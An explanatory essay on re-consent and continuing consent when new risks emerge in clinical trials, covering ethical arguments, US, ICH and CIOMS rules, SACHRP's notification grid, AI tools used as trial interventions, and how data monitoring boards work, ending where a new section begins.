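# Re-consent and dynamic consent when risks emerge during ongoing research, and whether AI agents should return for fresh authorization

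## Why can a consent given at the start stop being enough?

Re-consent is a process in which a person already enrolled in a study decides again, based on updated information, whether to continue. It is needed because people join while some of the risks are unknown, and those risks are often discovered through the study itself. Dynamic consent is a related arrangement, used mostly for collections of stored samples and health data, in which participants receive information through a digital platform and revise their choices over the years. A similar problem has begun to arise with AI agents, programs that keep acting for a person or organisation under a permission granted once.

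Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after researchers have explained what it involves and how it may affect them. Millum and Bromwich write in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that competent adults who give consent permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. A researcher who injects someone with an untested drug without consent wrongs that person even if the drug turns out to be harmless. *The ethics of clinical trials* lists three conditions for valid consent: the person gives it voluntarily, is competent to decide, and has adequate information.

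An independent ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB) must approve a study before anyone can enrol, and it keeps reviewing the study afterwards. The committee screens out research with unacceptable risks, but it judges for a population rather than for each participant. O'Rourke, Ali and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* that in low-risk trials run without consent, the committee decides before the study begins and with the target population in mind, so taking part may still trouble particular people.

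Most trials of new drugs also use randomisation, which assigns each participant to a treatment by chance. The resulting groups are similar on average, so a difference in outcomes is evidence that the treatment caused it. Blinding hides the assignment from participants, and usually from their doctors, because people who know what they are taking tend to report symptoms differently. The drawback for participants is that nobody chose their treatment to suit them individually, and they cannot tell which one they are getting.

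A participant has the right to withdraw at any time without penalty or loss of benefits otherwise due to her. This right used to be narrower. Under the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a subject could end the experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible. *The evolution of withdrawal* contrasts this condition with the later view that withdrawal needs no explanation. In *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010) ask why anyone should have such a right when people routinely bind themselves by contract, and they give five reasons. Investigators know far more than participants do, and the burdens of taking part are unusually hard to predict. Researchers can also recruit extra people in case some drop out, while a participant can't spread her risk over many trials or insure against it. The other two reasons are the special protection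 that societies give to the body and the public's trust in research.

### A trial of 2,000 people

Imagine a trial that randomly assigns 1,000 participants to a new drug and 1,000 to a placebo, an inactive look-alike. Neither the participants nor their doctors know who is taking which. Everyone signed a consent form that put the risk of serious liver injury on the drug at about 3 in 1,000. Midway through the trial, these injuries appear to be more common than that among participants taking the drug.

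A few extra cases can turn up by chance, so a monitoring board of independent experts will have to judge whether the excess is real. Nobody has lied to the participants, and the drug, dose and visit schedule have not changed since the first day. Only the evidence about the drug has changed. The news matters to all 2,000 participants because half of them face the risk and the blinding prevents them from knowing which half they are in.

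When new risks emerge during a study, one could argue that participants' consent has lapsed, that it stands until they withdraw it, or that it stands only if the researchers pass on what they learn.

### If consent lapses

The argument that consent can lapse starts from what a person has agreed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another's doing something to them, under a certain description. Suppose participants agreed to take a drug described as seriously injuring about 3 people in 1,000. If the drug in fact injures 10, the description no longer fits, and it seems to follow that nobody has agreed to the next dose. Similarly, in ordinary medical care, a change in circumstances can undo a patient's consent if the patient has not heard of the change and approved it, according to *Evaluating the quality of informed consent and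 contemporary clinical practices*, a study of doctors in South Africa.

The drug did not become more dangerous during the study. If its true rate is 10 in 1,000, that was also the rate on the first morning, so the description of the risk was false from the start. If consent strictly requires a true description, it follows, implausibly, that the 2,000 never consented and that the researchers have wronged every one of them since the first dose without any means of knowing it.

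A defender can reply that a lapse affects only later research. *Consent as a compositional act* takes this view of revocation by the participant, where revoking ends the period of consent but research done during that period keeps the consent it had. That is reasonable, but the lapse must still happen at a particular moment, and the only candidate left is when somebody learns of the higher rate. This leaves open who has to learn of it and how certain they must be. An excess of two or three cases in March may be gone by June, and a consent that lapses in spring and revives in summer gives nobody any guidance.

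An automatic lapse would also stop treatment for 1,000 people on the drug, some of whom may be doing well on it and would have accepted a higher risk. Stopping can also do harm. *What do international ethics guidelines say* lists a rule that when a patient withdraws consent and an abrupt end to therapy could be hazardous, the professional must explain the danger and seek consent to continue. That conversation is at least as necessary when consent lapses without the patient's knowledge, because she hasn't chosen to stop.

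Wendler and Rackoff (2002), in *Consent for Continuing Research Participation*, offered something more workable. On their view investigators should treat the initial consent as valid unless there is a material change in the protocol, in the participant's clinical state or in her personal situation. They distinguished four forms that continuing consent can take:

- re-consent, for significant changes, with an impartial witness to document it
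- ongoing consent, for minor changes
- reaffirmation, in which researchers periodically invite participants to reflect on taking part
- dissent, in which the participant leaves.

Prentice and colleagues, in *Maintaining Informed Consent Validity during Lengthy Research Protocols*, endorse the default and count newly discovered serious risks among the changes that override it. The liver injuries, if real, are clearly such a risk. But this rule is about when investigators should go back to participants, and it doesn't imply that everyone taking the drug between the discovery and the new signature is doing so without consent.

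### If consent stands until withdrawn

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why people can take back consent but not a promise. In his example, Alfred asks a friend to pierce his ear, then loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. Piercing the ear would now be wrong, even though Alfred agreed last week and will regret tomorrow that it did not happen. If Alfred had promised to help someone move house, changing his mind would not release him from the promise.

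Dougherty argues that people are best served by a general rule under which present dissent overrides past consent, because it gives them flexibility and reduces mistakes about whether someone consents. He rejects autonomy as the explanation, since a person's past decision is as much their own as their present one. The rule doesn't make consent expire by itself, so earlier consent remains in force until the person objects.

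Under this rule, all 2,000 people in the trial still consent, dosing continues, and anyone who wants to leave may do so. The rule raises no puzzle about dates, and it is hard to fault as an account of what a refusal does.

But then the right to withdraw is the only protection, and participants need a reason to use it. Take a woman on the drug who feels well. Suppose the true rate of serious liver injury is 15 in 1,000, five times the stated rate. Then 985 of every 1,000 people on the drug will never have one, and she is very probably among them. She can't detect the higher risk from how she feels. She doesn't meet the other participants, and if she did, she couldn't tell which treatment each was getting. The excess is visible only in the results by treatment group, which she can't see. So after the excess is discovered, she knows of no more reason to leave than she did before, and her turning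 up for the next appointment is no evidence that she would accept a risk of 15 in 1,000.

Schaefer and Wertheimer call the right to withdraw a failsafe in case oversight of the original consent fails. It works for some burdens, such as blood draws a participant finds unbearable, because nobody needs to inform her of them. But she has to be told about a rare injury to other people, so the failsafe then depends on the researchers, the better-informed party it is supposed to guard against. Dougherty justifies the right by the flexibility it gives participants, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything has changed.

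A participant's attendance at a visit can renew her consent only if she has received any new information. Schaefer and Wertheimer doubt that "continual consent" is the basis of the right to withdraw. They give the example of a furniture maker who must deliver 500 beds by June or pay a penalty. If agreements bound people only while both parties kept agreeing, his contract would be void, and so would most commercial contracts. Anyone who accepts that his contract is valid still needs a reason to treat research differently. SACHRP's *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), from a US federal advisory committee on research protections, accepts that continued attendance may signify continuing consent in some cases, after the participant has received the new information.

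Consent can also weaken as participants forget what they were told. Prentice and colleagues cite evidence that people in long studies forget the risks and purpose of the research, and that some are unsure whether they are in a study. They listed six things a participant must still know for her consent to remain valid, including that she is in a study, that she may leave, and that leaving will not affect her usual care. They also wrote a seven-question check and tried it informally on 11 patients with schizophrenia. Staff mostly agreed on how to score answers about risks and the right to withdraw, but agreed much less on answers about the purpose of the research. Such a small sample is weak evidence of how common the problem is. If a participant answers wrongly, they propose explaining again and removing her from the study only as a last resort.

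### If consent depends on what the researchers pass on

Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that disclosure mainly prevents illegitimate control over another person's decision, which they class as a form of fraud. They reject the usual view that researchers must disclose information because participants have to understand what they agree to. Consent can therefore be valid even if the participant did not understand everything the researcher had to disclose, but manipulating the information can invalidate it.

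That argument concerns the request for consent, but it applies rather well to people already enrolled. Before the researchers learned of the extra liver injuries, they had withheld nothing, so the consent was good despite the wrong figure. Once they know, they have information the woman on the drug would want before her next dose. She can judge for herself whether to stay if they tell her, but if they withhold it for six months, her participation rests on their judgement. This resolves the date problem, because the consent depends on what researchers do with what they know, and honest ignorance does not undermine it.

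Many people in research ethics also describe consent as something that continues throughout a study. In *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, a review of long-running studies, Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015) object to treating consent as a snapshot and prefer to see it as the start of a relationship. Their review excludes drug-safety findings in trials. SACHRP describes consent as a process that keeps participants informed until their part in the study ends, with new information giving them an explicit occasion to decide whether to stay.

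The conditional reading seems closer to the truth than the alternative, which is that consent stands until withdrawn and researchers have a separate duty to keep people informed. O'Rourke and colleagues give the alternative some support, because they find reasons to inform participants even when nobody is asking for consent, such as respect for persons and people's interest in understanding what they are involved in. On that view, researchers who hid the liver injuries for six months broke a duty but still had the participants' consent, whereas on the conditional reading they had no valid consent for the doses given in those months. The hidden injuries bear directly on whether to stay in the study, which is the one decision the right to withdraw exists to protect, and agreement that lasts only because someone is controlling what the participant knows is a poor authorisation.

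The conditional account also has gaps. It is unclear who counts as "the researchers", because in a blinded trial the doctor who sees the woman every month does not know about the excess, and the board members who do know have never met her. The account also leaves open how strong the evidence must be before anyone has to tell participants, and whether telling them is enough or they must decide again. Finally, researchers who never count the liver injuries have no findings to conceal, so under this account their participants' consent would remain valid. To prevent this, the account must require researchers to monitor for harm as well as disclose it.

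### An accepted unknown and a wrong number

So far, the risk figure on the consent form has been too low. Suppose instead that participants had read that few people had ever taken the drug and that nobody yet knew what it did to the liver, and they signed anyway. Midway through the study, researchers find that it causes serious liver injuries in 10 of every 1,000 people who take it.

In retrospect, a participant who accepted an unknown risk was not misinformed, even if her liver fails. That outcome is terrible, but it falls within the description she consented to. A participant who was told the risk was 3 in 1,000 has a complaint that the first lacks, because she based her decision on a false number from the researchers. How serious the complaint is depends on how the number came about. Under UK Department of Health guidance, as quoted in the trial protocol *Preventative tele-health supported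 services for early stage chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, misrepresenting the nature or purpose of a procedure invalidates consent. An honest underestimate of one side effect misrepresents neither. If the researchers had known the true rate and printed a lower one, the consent would have been invalid from the start on Bromwich and Millum's reasoning.

The difference mostly disappears when participants decide whether to stay, because both need the new figure. Agreeing to join after a blanket warning about unknown risks doesn't show whether a person would accept a known risk of 10 in 1,000. The participant who was given the wrong number arguably needs the new one sooner, since she may be relying on a false belief, for instance when she decides whether to mention a week of tiredness to her doctor. *Premature consent and patient duties* discusses a small class of facts, including trial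 risks, about which professionals are obliged to correct even a false belief that the patient clings to. That obligation must be stronger when the belief came from the professionals' own consent form.

Most real forms fall between the two cases, because a stated risk is an estimate. Suppose the 3 in 1,000 came from three injuries among 1,000 earlier volunteers. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 9 in 1,000. If a participant saw that range and signed, a later finding of 8 in 1,000 falls within the uncertainty she accepted. If she saw only the 3 in 1,000, she has a much stronger claim that the form misled her, even though the evidence was the same. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* counts communicating uncertainties, as well as risks, as a core obligation of informed consent. Researchers who give only the single figure make the form easier to read, but they replace an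 uncertainty that participants might have knowingly accepted with a statement that can prove false.

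## What must participants be told, and when must they be asked again?

Researchers who learn that a drug causes liver injury more often than the consent form stated must tell the people taking it. The US rules and the main international guidelines agree on this, although the US rules impose the requirement in an unusual way. The rules and guidelines agree less on whether participants must then consent again, and they leave much of that decision to the ethics committee.

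### What the rules require

In the United States, the Common Rule, a regulation shared by federal departments, covers research they conduct or support. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules cover trials of new drugs and devices. Section 46.116(c)(5) of the Common Rule requires the information people receive before they enrol to include, "when appropriate", a statement that researchers will provide significant new findings that may relate to a participant's willingness to continue (Department of Health and Human Services, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). The FDA's section 50.25(b)(5) has almost the same wording (eCFR, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*).

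Read literally, both provisions require researchers to promise participants new findings but don't require them to keep that promise. SACHRP nevertheless considers it clear that researchers must provide the findings. Section 46.115(a)(7) of the Common Rule supports this view. It requires institutions to retain the statements of new findings that researchers gave participants "as required by" the consent provision, and there would be nothing to retain if the duty ended with the consent form. The FDA's 2014 draft *Informed Consent Information Sheet* likewise discusses when findings "must be communicated to subjects". Researchers who withhold findings also mislead participants, who were promised such news and will reasonably take silence to mean that nothing has come up.

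Many international trials follow the good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies. Its current version, E6(R3), took effect in the EU in July 2025. Section 2.8.2 of the consolidated text, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), says participants should learn "in a timely manner" of anything new that may be relevant to their willingness to continue. Investigators should document the conversation and the participant's confirmation that she is willing to stay. Someone must also assess whether re-consent is needed, and the guideline gives emerging safety concerns as an example of when it is. The participant's confirmation is therefore expected even when nobody thinks re-consent is necessary. Revised consent materials should mark the new information clearly,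 and the ethics committee should approve them before use.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) has the strictest wording. Guideline 9 of its *International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans* (2016), which SACHRP quotes, requires researchers to "renew the informed consent of each participant" when the conditions or procedures of the research change substantively, or when new information could affect willingness to continue. The ethics committee must approve the renewal. The requirement to renew consent seems to rule out sending only a letter.

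A CIOMS draft went further, according to comments from ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals (*Revision of CIOMS 2002 International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research*, 2016). The draft had researchers check at "pre-determined intervals" that each participant was still willing to take part, even if the study's design and objectives had not changed. ACRP asked what interval would be appropriate. The final commentary, as SACHRP quotes it, requires researchers to ensure continued willingness in long-term studies but does not specify an interval.

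EU Regulation 536/2014, as quoted by SACHRP, defines a "substantial modification" as any change to a trial that is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability and robustness of the data. Ethics committees must approve such changes. SACHRP notes that the Regulation gives no guidance on when participants should re-consent, but elsewhere in the same document SACHRP describes substantial modifications as the EU's trigger for re-consent. The definition would make a poor trigger, because a switch to a more accurate laboratory method could qualify even if it didn't matter to participants. The extra liver injuries might not qualify, since nobody has changed the trial.

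ICH expects investigators obtaining consent to follow the ethical principles that originate in the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association revised in 2024. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* (Wong and Hsu, 2026) describes the Declaration and the ICH and CIOMS guidelines as requiring ongoing review, including periodic reassessment of risks against benefits and the option of modifying or suspending a trial. This reassessment determines whether the trial should continue, but a participant may want to leave even if the committee is right to continue it, and she needs the information to decide.

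### Notification and re-consent

SACHRP uses "re-consent" only for repeating the complete consent process, with a document that contains every required element and replaces the original. Anything lighter is notification, such as a conversation, a letter, or an addendum, which is a short supplement to the original form that doesn't repeat what has stayed the same. A participant who receives a notification can still reconsider, and researchers may ask her to sign to show that she is staying. A signed addendum therefore counts as notification, although signing it can be as real a decision as signing a full form.

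SACHRP wants committees to choose the least burdensome method that suits the circumstances. Its example of excess is making participants initial every page of a revised form after each minor change. Overusing re-consent takes time, and University of Kentucky (2025) guidance warns that it may also lead participants to see the consent process as less important. Southlake's *Guidelines for Providing New Information* (2026), from a Canadian research ethics board, adds that a full revised form can dilute the impact of a significant finding by surrounding it with irrelevant material. Both warnings are plausible, but they are institutional advice, not measurements of how participants react.

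François Houÿez, a patient advocate who has taken part in seven trials, gave his personal view in slides for an EMA workshop, *Informed consent of trial participants* (2025). He wanted re-consent documents to cover only the new information and fit on one page. He also reported that participants often think they are giving something up when they sign a consent form, without being clear what. If he is right, a request for another signature may worry people for reasons unrelated to the new information.

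A new risk figure is of limited use to a long-term participant who has forgotten that she may leave. The full consent form would remind her, but an addendum can do so in two sentences.

Researchers need to contact participants only when the information is material. SACHRP bases this threshold on the regulation's phrase about willingness to continue, and advises committees to consider whether a reasonable person would think the information important. The Common Rule applies its reasonable-person standard only to people deciding whether to join, so SACHRP is extending it to current participants. That seems right, since a fact that would matter to someone considering a drug should also matter to someone already taking it. The FDA's consent rules still had no reasonable-person standard in June 2026, although the FDA's *Guidance for IRBs, clinical investigators, and sponsors* mentioned work on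 harmonising them with the Common Rule.

It matters a lot whether a rule covers information that *may* affect willingness to take part or only information that is *likely* to. Suppose 5% of the 2,000 people in the liver trial would leave if they heard the new figure. The news is unlikely to change any one participant's decision, but silence would keep 100 people in a trial they would have left. Under the US, ICH and CIOMS wording, researchers have to tell everyone.

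Some exceptions could lead a careless committee to the opposite answer. Southlake does not require its consent update form when a revision is "unlikely to affect" participants' willingness to continue. McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Informed Consent in Clinical Investigations* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports a similar exception in the guidance the FDA finalised in August 2023. These exceptions are dangerous only if committees ask whether most participants would stay, rather than whether the news is unlikely to change any participant's decision.

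### From a finding to a decision

SACHRP's advice leaves several practical decisions to the committee. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets them out for its own committees in a tip sheet, *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects*. Together, the tip sheet, the ICH guideline and the federal rules on records make a workable procedure.

**Is the information material?** SACHRP's first appendix, which HHS publishes, has seven examples of changes that researchers should disclose:

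- a new risk from the research
- a known risk that turns out to be more frequent or more severe
- an unexpected problem that creates new risks, such as a data breach
- a smaller expected benefit
- more burden or discomfort
- a new alternative treatment
- an effect of taking part on other treatments, for instance if the study drug makes them work less well.

NIH adds a change of the lead investigator or of the only contact person on the consent form. It also lists things that may not affect current participants' willingness to continue, including changes that apply only to future participants. In the same list, it observes that most trials don't disclose interim results until they have ended. That fits awkwardly with the rest of the advice, because the evidence for a new risk is often an interim result, and withholding interim data needs its own justification.

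Participants may be at different stages of a study, so sometimes only a few of them need to be told about a new risk. NIH warns committees against the phrase "active subjects" because investigators interpret it differently. For example, a man who stopped taking the drug last month but still comes in for blood tests might count as active at one hospital and inactive at another, so an instruction to inform active subjects could miss him.

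When a new risk emerges, the ethics committee can require researchers to tell participants immediately or by a deadline, or it can let researchers wait until the next visit. Under University of Kentucky guidance, researchers check when that visit is. If it is six weeks away, a participant on a daily pill would take 42 more doses before hearing about the risk. Sometimes even a day is too long to wait. In the 2016 Rennes drug trial, volunteers took another dose the morning after one of them was hospitalized.

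SACHRP's second appendix sorts new information into minor, significant and major changes. A minor change probably wouldn't alter a participant's balance of risk and benefit or her willingness to take part. A significant change might. A major change alters the overall balance and is likely to affect willingness. The recommended method for informing participants depends on the category, the urgency and how far the study has progressed.

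Much of the resulting grid is simple. If recruitment hasn't begun, everyone will get an updated full form. Once it has begun, a minor change calls only for a conversation and a note in the study record. So does any change, however large, after treatment has finished. The remaining recommendations, for people already enrolled, are these:

| Stage of the study | Urgency | Significant change | Major change |
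|---|---|---|---|
| Still recruiting | Not time-sensitive, or time-sensitive | Signed information sheet or addendum | Full re-consent |
| Still recruiting | Urgent | Conversation, then signed sheet or addendum | Conversation, then full re-consent |
| Recruitment closed, treatment continuing | Not time-sensitive | Signed sheet or addendum | Signed sheet or addendum |
| Recruitment closed, treatment continuing | Time-sensitive or urgent | Conversation, then signed sheet or addendum | Conversation, then signed sheet or addendum |

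Enrolled participants go through full re-consent only while the study is still recruiting, probably because researchers must already revise the full form for new recruits. This is convenient for the researchers but has little to do with enrolled participants, whose interest in a liver finding is the same before and after recruitment closes. The time-sensitive cases are also odd, because participants hear major news in a conversation first if recruitment has closed but wait for the full form if it is still open. Researchers can easily fix this by phoning everyone.

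The rules work poorly once treatment is over. McDermott reports that, under the FDA's guidance, researchers needn't give additional information to someone who has completed active participation. This follows from a test based on willingness to continue, since that person has nothing left to continue. But a woman may well want her liver tested a month after her last dose, so SACHRP's conversation is the better answer. SACHRP also recognises that some treatments never end, such as an implanted device, and leaves the study team and the committee to decide whether people with implants should sign something.

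Investigators usually propose a re-consent plan, and the ethics committee decides whether to approve it. NIH committees can make the plan stricter or reduce the burden on participants. At Mass General Brigham (2024), a committee that disagrees with the plan determines who must re-consent, when and how. The Common Rule lets the chair or an experienced member review minor changes to a study without a full meeting. The ICH guideline allows investigators to depart from the protocol to remove an immediate hazard and report to the committee afterwards, so a doctor can stop a drug before the committee agrees on the wording of a consent addendum.

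SACHRP considers a note in the participant's record enough to document a conversation about new information. If researchers use a revised consent form to document a participant's willingness to continue, Mass General Brigham requires the participant to sign and date it. Under the ICH guideline, participants should also receive a copy of any update. The Common Rule requires institutions to keep records of the research for at least three years after it ends. Without notes of these conversations, nobody can later check whether every participant was told.

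### Three changes to the same trial

Suppose the monitoring board has concluded that the drug causes serious liver injury in 15 of every 1,000 people, not 3, and has recommended that participants re-consent. SACHRP lists a higher frequency of harm as an example of material information. The finding is major and urgent, and it affects all 2,000 participants, including those who have already stopped treatment. Recruitment has closed, so SACHRP's grid calls for a conversation followed by a signed addendum.

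ICH and CIOMS both point to re-consent in this case. In practice, re-consent may differ little from a good addendum. The addendum should give the old figure and the new one, the symptoms to watch for, the alternatives, how to stop the drug safely, and a reminder that leaving carries no penalty. If a participant discusses all this with a doctor and then signs to stay, she has decided again based on updated information. There seems little reason for her to also reread the pages about parking and blood samples.

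Mayo Clinic requires researchers to re-consent participants within 30 days when a study's risks increase, but the 30 days begin when the approved consent document becomes available. If approval took three weeks, a participant could take a daily pill for 51 days before researchers had to re-consent her. Researchers should therefore phone participants before formal re-consent and record what they decide on the call about their next dose.

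Suppose instead that there was no liver finding, and the sponsor wants to follow participants for two more years after treatment. SACHRP mentions longer follow-up as something researchers may simply tell participants about. But it also lists a longer study among the most commonly cited examples of information that could affect willingness to continue, and NIH does the same with longer follow-up.

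The best way to reconcile these is to look at what participants must do during the extra time. A yearly phone call is a small burden. If researchers explain the calls and the participant takes the next one, that can reasonably count as agreement. A yearly liver biopsy is painful and risky, so she should sign a consent form before the first one. Yet SACHRP's grid would require only a conversation even for the biopsy, because treatment has finished. The grid is too lenient there, because participants can still face burdens after they stop taking the drug.

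Longer follow-up also differs from the liver finding because it goes beyond what participants agreed to. US consent information must include the expected duration of participation, so someone who agreed to two years has not agreed to four. At Mayo Clinic, researchers must re-consent participants before involving them in a procedural change. If a participant doesn't reply to the letter about follow-up, her involvement should end on the original date.

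Finally, suppose the sponsor raises the enrolment target from 2,000 to 2,400. SACHRP doesn't think participants need to be told about this, or about changes to the entry criteria that don't affect them, such as raising the upper age limit from 60 to 70. Consent forms often state the approximate number of participants, so new recruits should get a form with the new number, but people who have already enrolled can keep the old one. The committee should still find out why the sponsor wants 400 more people. If the drug appears to work less well than expected, so that a larger trial is needed to detect its effect, then participants should be told, because SACHRP's list of things to disclose includes a reduction in the expected benefit.

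### When the treatment is an AI tool

A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, but developers may retrain an AI tool halfway through. Participants may then be using something different from what they agreed to. Wong and Hsu propose rules for this in trials with children, where parents give permission and children who are able to do so give their own assent. They would require re-consent in any of three circumstances:

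- Developers update, retrain or replace the model in a way that meaningfully alters its risks, its decisions or its use of data.
- Monitoring finds that the tool performs worse for some demographic groups.
- Researchers want to use data in ways that the original consent did not cover.

If monitoring detects bias, researchers would explain it to participants in the affected groups, who could then leave or stay.

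Materially changing a model is a substantive change in procedures of the kind CIOMS describes, so it fits easily under existing guidance. Bias is more like the liver injuries, since researchers can discover it without any change to the tool. AI tools can also get worse without anyone altering them. A speech model that worked well at one clinic may make more mistakes when the trial expands to another clinic where children have a different accent.

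For several of these problems, Wong and Hsu recommend numerical thresholds that institutions can adapt. A performance gap of more than 5% between demographic groups would lead to an expedited review. So would a fall of more than 10% in sensitivity or specificity (how reliably the tool detects a condition and how reliably it rules one out), with a seven-day deadline. If anyone changed the model, its software version, its training data or its decision logic without approval, the ethics committee would suspend enrolment, hold a full review and assess whether participants must re-consent. A minor software fix would therefore go to the committee, but families would not necessarily have to consent again.

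The 5% threshold would be unreliable in a small trial. Suppose a tool assesses each of 100 children once and is right 80% of the time for boys and girls alike, with 50 of each. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.08,

or 8 percentage points. A gap of more than 5 points would then appear by chance about half the time, even though the tool is perfectly fair. Wong and Hsu want reports on this every quarter, so a false alarm within the first year would be very likely. An expedited review is a sensible response to such a gap. Telling parents that the tool is biased against their daughters would not be, until somebody has checked that the difference is larger than chance would explain. Several assessments of each child would help.

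Wong and Hsu's example is a Taiwanese trial of an AI-assisted speech-therapy app for 100 children aged 3 to 7 with dysarthria, a speech disorder. An interim review found incomplete or wrongly signed consent forms and inconsistent eligibility screening. Researchers contacted the families whose forms were defective, explained the study again and obtained proper signatures. This repair was useful, but it had nothing to do with a retrained model or detected bias. Wong and Hsu present the case to illustrate their proposal, not as evidence that it works.

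They also include annual renewal of consent in moderate-risk trials, a trigger that depends only on the calendar, like the fixed intervals in the CIOMS draft. Annual renewal could help parents who have forgotten what they agreed to, but if developers retrain the model in February, a renewal in December comes too late.

### How much should committees decide for themselves?

All this leaves much to local judgement, and one objection is that participants facing the same risk will be treated differently. SACHRP accepts that practice varies. Sponsors and investigators often submit a revised form and recommend that everyone re-consent, and SACHRP notes a lack of data on whether committees question these requests. It thinks sites probably also differ widely in how they carry out a committee's instructions. Two people taking the same drug in separate trials could learn of the same risk weeks apart,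 one by phone and the other from a long form at her next visit.

The Common Rule generally requires US institutions working together on a study to rely on one ethics committee for the American part of it, so they should all receive the same instructions. Instructions still differ between trials and between countries.

SACHRP replies that circumstances vary, so committees need the freedom to choose a method that suits each case. It recommends guidance to make practice more consistent but sees no need for new regulation, given the lack of evidence that participants are missing information.

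The argument from varying circumstances is good when applied to methods. "Longer follow-up" can mean a phone call or a biopsy, and a rule that prescribed the same form for both would not suit one of them. The argument from missing evidence is much weaker. If nobody has collected data on what committees and sites do with new findings, we would expect no reported failures whether or not participants are hearing about those findings.

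Flexibility about deadlines is also harder to defend. Committees may reasonably disagree about whether a participant with a new liver risk should sign one page or twelve, but it is hard to think of a good reason to let her take the drug for another month without a phone call. A regulator could require researchers to contact participants within a few days of confirming a serious new risk and let the committee choose the form.

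## How does a monitoring board decide that a risk is real?

Any deadline for contacting participants starts when somebody confirms a serious new risk, and in a blinded trial very few people can do that. The participants' doctors and the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) don't know who is taking the drug, and the ethics committee generally sees only pooled figures. If 12 of 2,000 participants had serious liver injuries, the doctors, sponsor and committee could learn the total but not whether the injuries were split six and six or nine and three between the two trial groups.

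A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is a group of independent experts who examine the results by treatment group while the trial runs, then advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop it. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the board is often the only group with access to unblinded results on both safety and effectiveness.

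Some harms can be recognised without comparing the drug and placebo groups. Agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of certain white blood cells, is so unusual that a single case can suggest that the drug caused it, and the sponsor's own safety staff may spot it. A heart attack in a trial of older people is much harder to interpret, because some of them would have had one anyway. The liver injuries are also hard to interpret, because people on the placebo have them too.

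Outside monitoring boards go back to a 1967 report by advisers to the US National Heart Institute. The advisers argued that someone had to watch the accumulating results to keep participants safe, but that the people who designed and ran a trial could not be fully objective about its results.

### Who the members are and how they work

The sponsor usually appoints the board, sometimes with a steering committee. Most members are clinicians who know the disease or people with experience running trials, and the FDA wants a biostatistician among them. It also suggests considering a medical ethicist for unusually risky trials. It does not ask for a patient, although the board has to judge whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms for the people taking it.

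Board members should have no other role in the trial and, apart from their fee, no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with well-known strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (Ellenberg, 2012) points out that these conditions are hard to meet because the most knowledgeable experts are also the most likely to have some connection to the study. It gives the example of rofecoxib (Vioxx), a drug that its manufacturer withdrew because of cardiovascular harms. The chair of the board for one important rofecoxib trial turned out to have significant financial ties to the manufacturer, and nobody can prove or rule out that they affected his judgement.

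Public funders can interfere too. Ellenberg reports that staff of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute took part in monitoring sessions for the Women's Health Initiative, a set of trials the institute funded, and at times pressed the board about its recommendations. The institute has since changed its policy so that boards can meet without its staff. Ellenberg suggests that the FDA, or a central ethics committee where a trial has one, could vet board members for conflicts of interest. Either would be better than leaving the choice of members to the sponsor alone, though the FDA would need more staff.

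A written charter sets out when the board meets, what data members see, who may attend, and what the board can recommend. Members should agree to it before the first interim analysis, and ideally before anyone enrols, because people who have already seen the results could choose rules that suit them.

An independent statistician then prepares the results by treatment group. This person presents the analyses but has no vote, and is separate from the statistician who sits on the board. Ellenberg illustrates the reason for this separation from the trial's own staff with a trial meant to show improvement in heart failure. Suppose another study reports that the same drug prolongs survival, and the sponsor considers making survival the main outcome. If the trial's statistician already knows how survival looks in the interim data, any advice she gives about the switch is open to suspicion. An outsider,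 however, may know the trial less well and explain it badly to the board.

Meetings usually have an open and a closed session. The sponsor and investigators can attend the open session, which covers recruitment, dropouts and data quality. Only the board members and the statistician who prepared the analyses attend the closed session, where they compare the groups. The printed results often label the groups A and B so that a mislaid copy doesn't reveal which treatment each group received. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) recommends that the members themselves know which group is which. Otherwise they could not weigh benefits against harms, and they might treat a trend towards harm the same way as an equally large trend towards benefit.

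After the closed session, the board usually recommends continuing the trial as designed, and its written report may be a single sentence. The sponsor and any investigator who receives the report would read the same sentence whether the liver injuries were split evenly or nine to three, so they could easily mistake it for reassurance that the drug is safe.

The sponsor decides whether to accept a recommendation, and should act as quickly as possible if participants are in imminent danger.

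### When a trial must have a board

FDA regulations require a monitoring board only for emergency research that an ethics committee has allowed to go ahead without consent from every participant. For all other trials, the FDA only gives advice. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Veterans Affairs have required boards for some of the trials they sponsor.

The 2006 guidance recommends considering a board when an interim result might make it unethical to continue the trial, when there are already signs of serious toxicity, or when participants are fragile, such as children or very elderly people. It also recommends considering one for large, long trials at several hospitals. In the 2024 draft, the FDA strongly recommends a board whenever participants are at risk of serious illness or death. The liver trial should therefore have a board under either document, but no FDA regulation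 would require its sponsor to appoint one.

In a very short trial, participants may have taken every dose before a board can meet. The FDA's solution is to build in pauses, for instance before each increase in dose, so that the board can review the results so far.

The draft is meant to replace the 2006 guidance, but the FDA has not finalised it, so the 2006 document is still the agency's official advice. In July 2026 the FDA still described the draft on its web page as neither final nor in effect. No final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list of its 2026 drug guidances that runs into October.

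### Why repeated looks mislead

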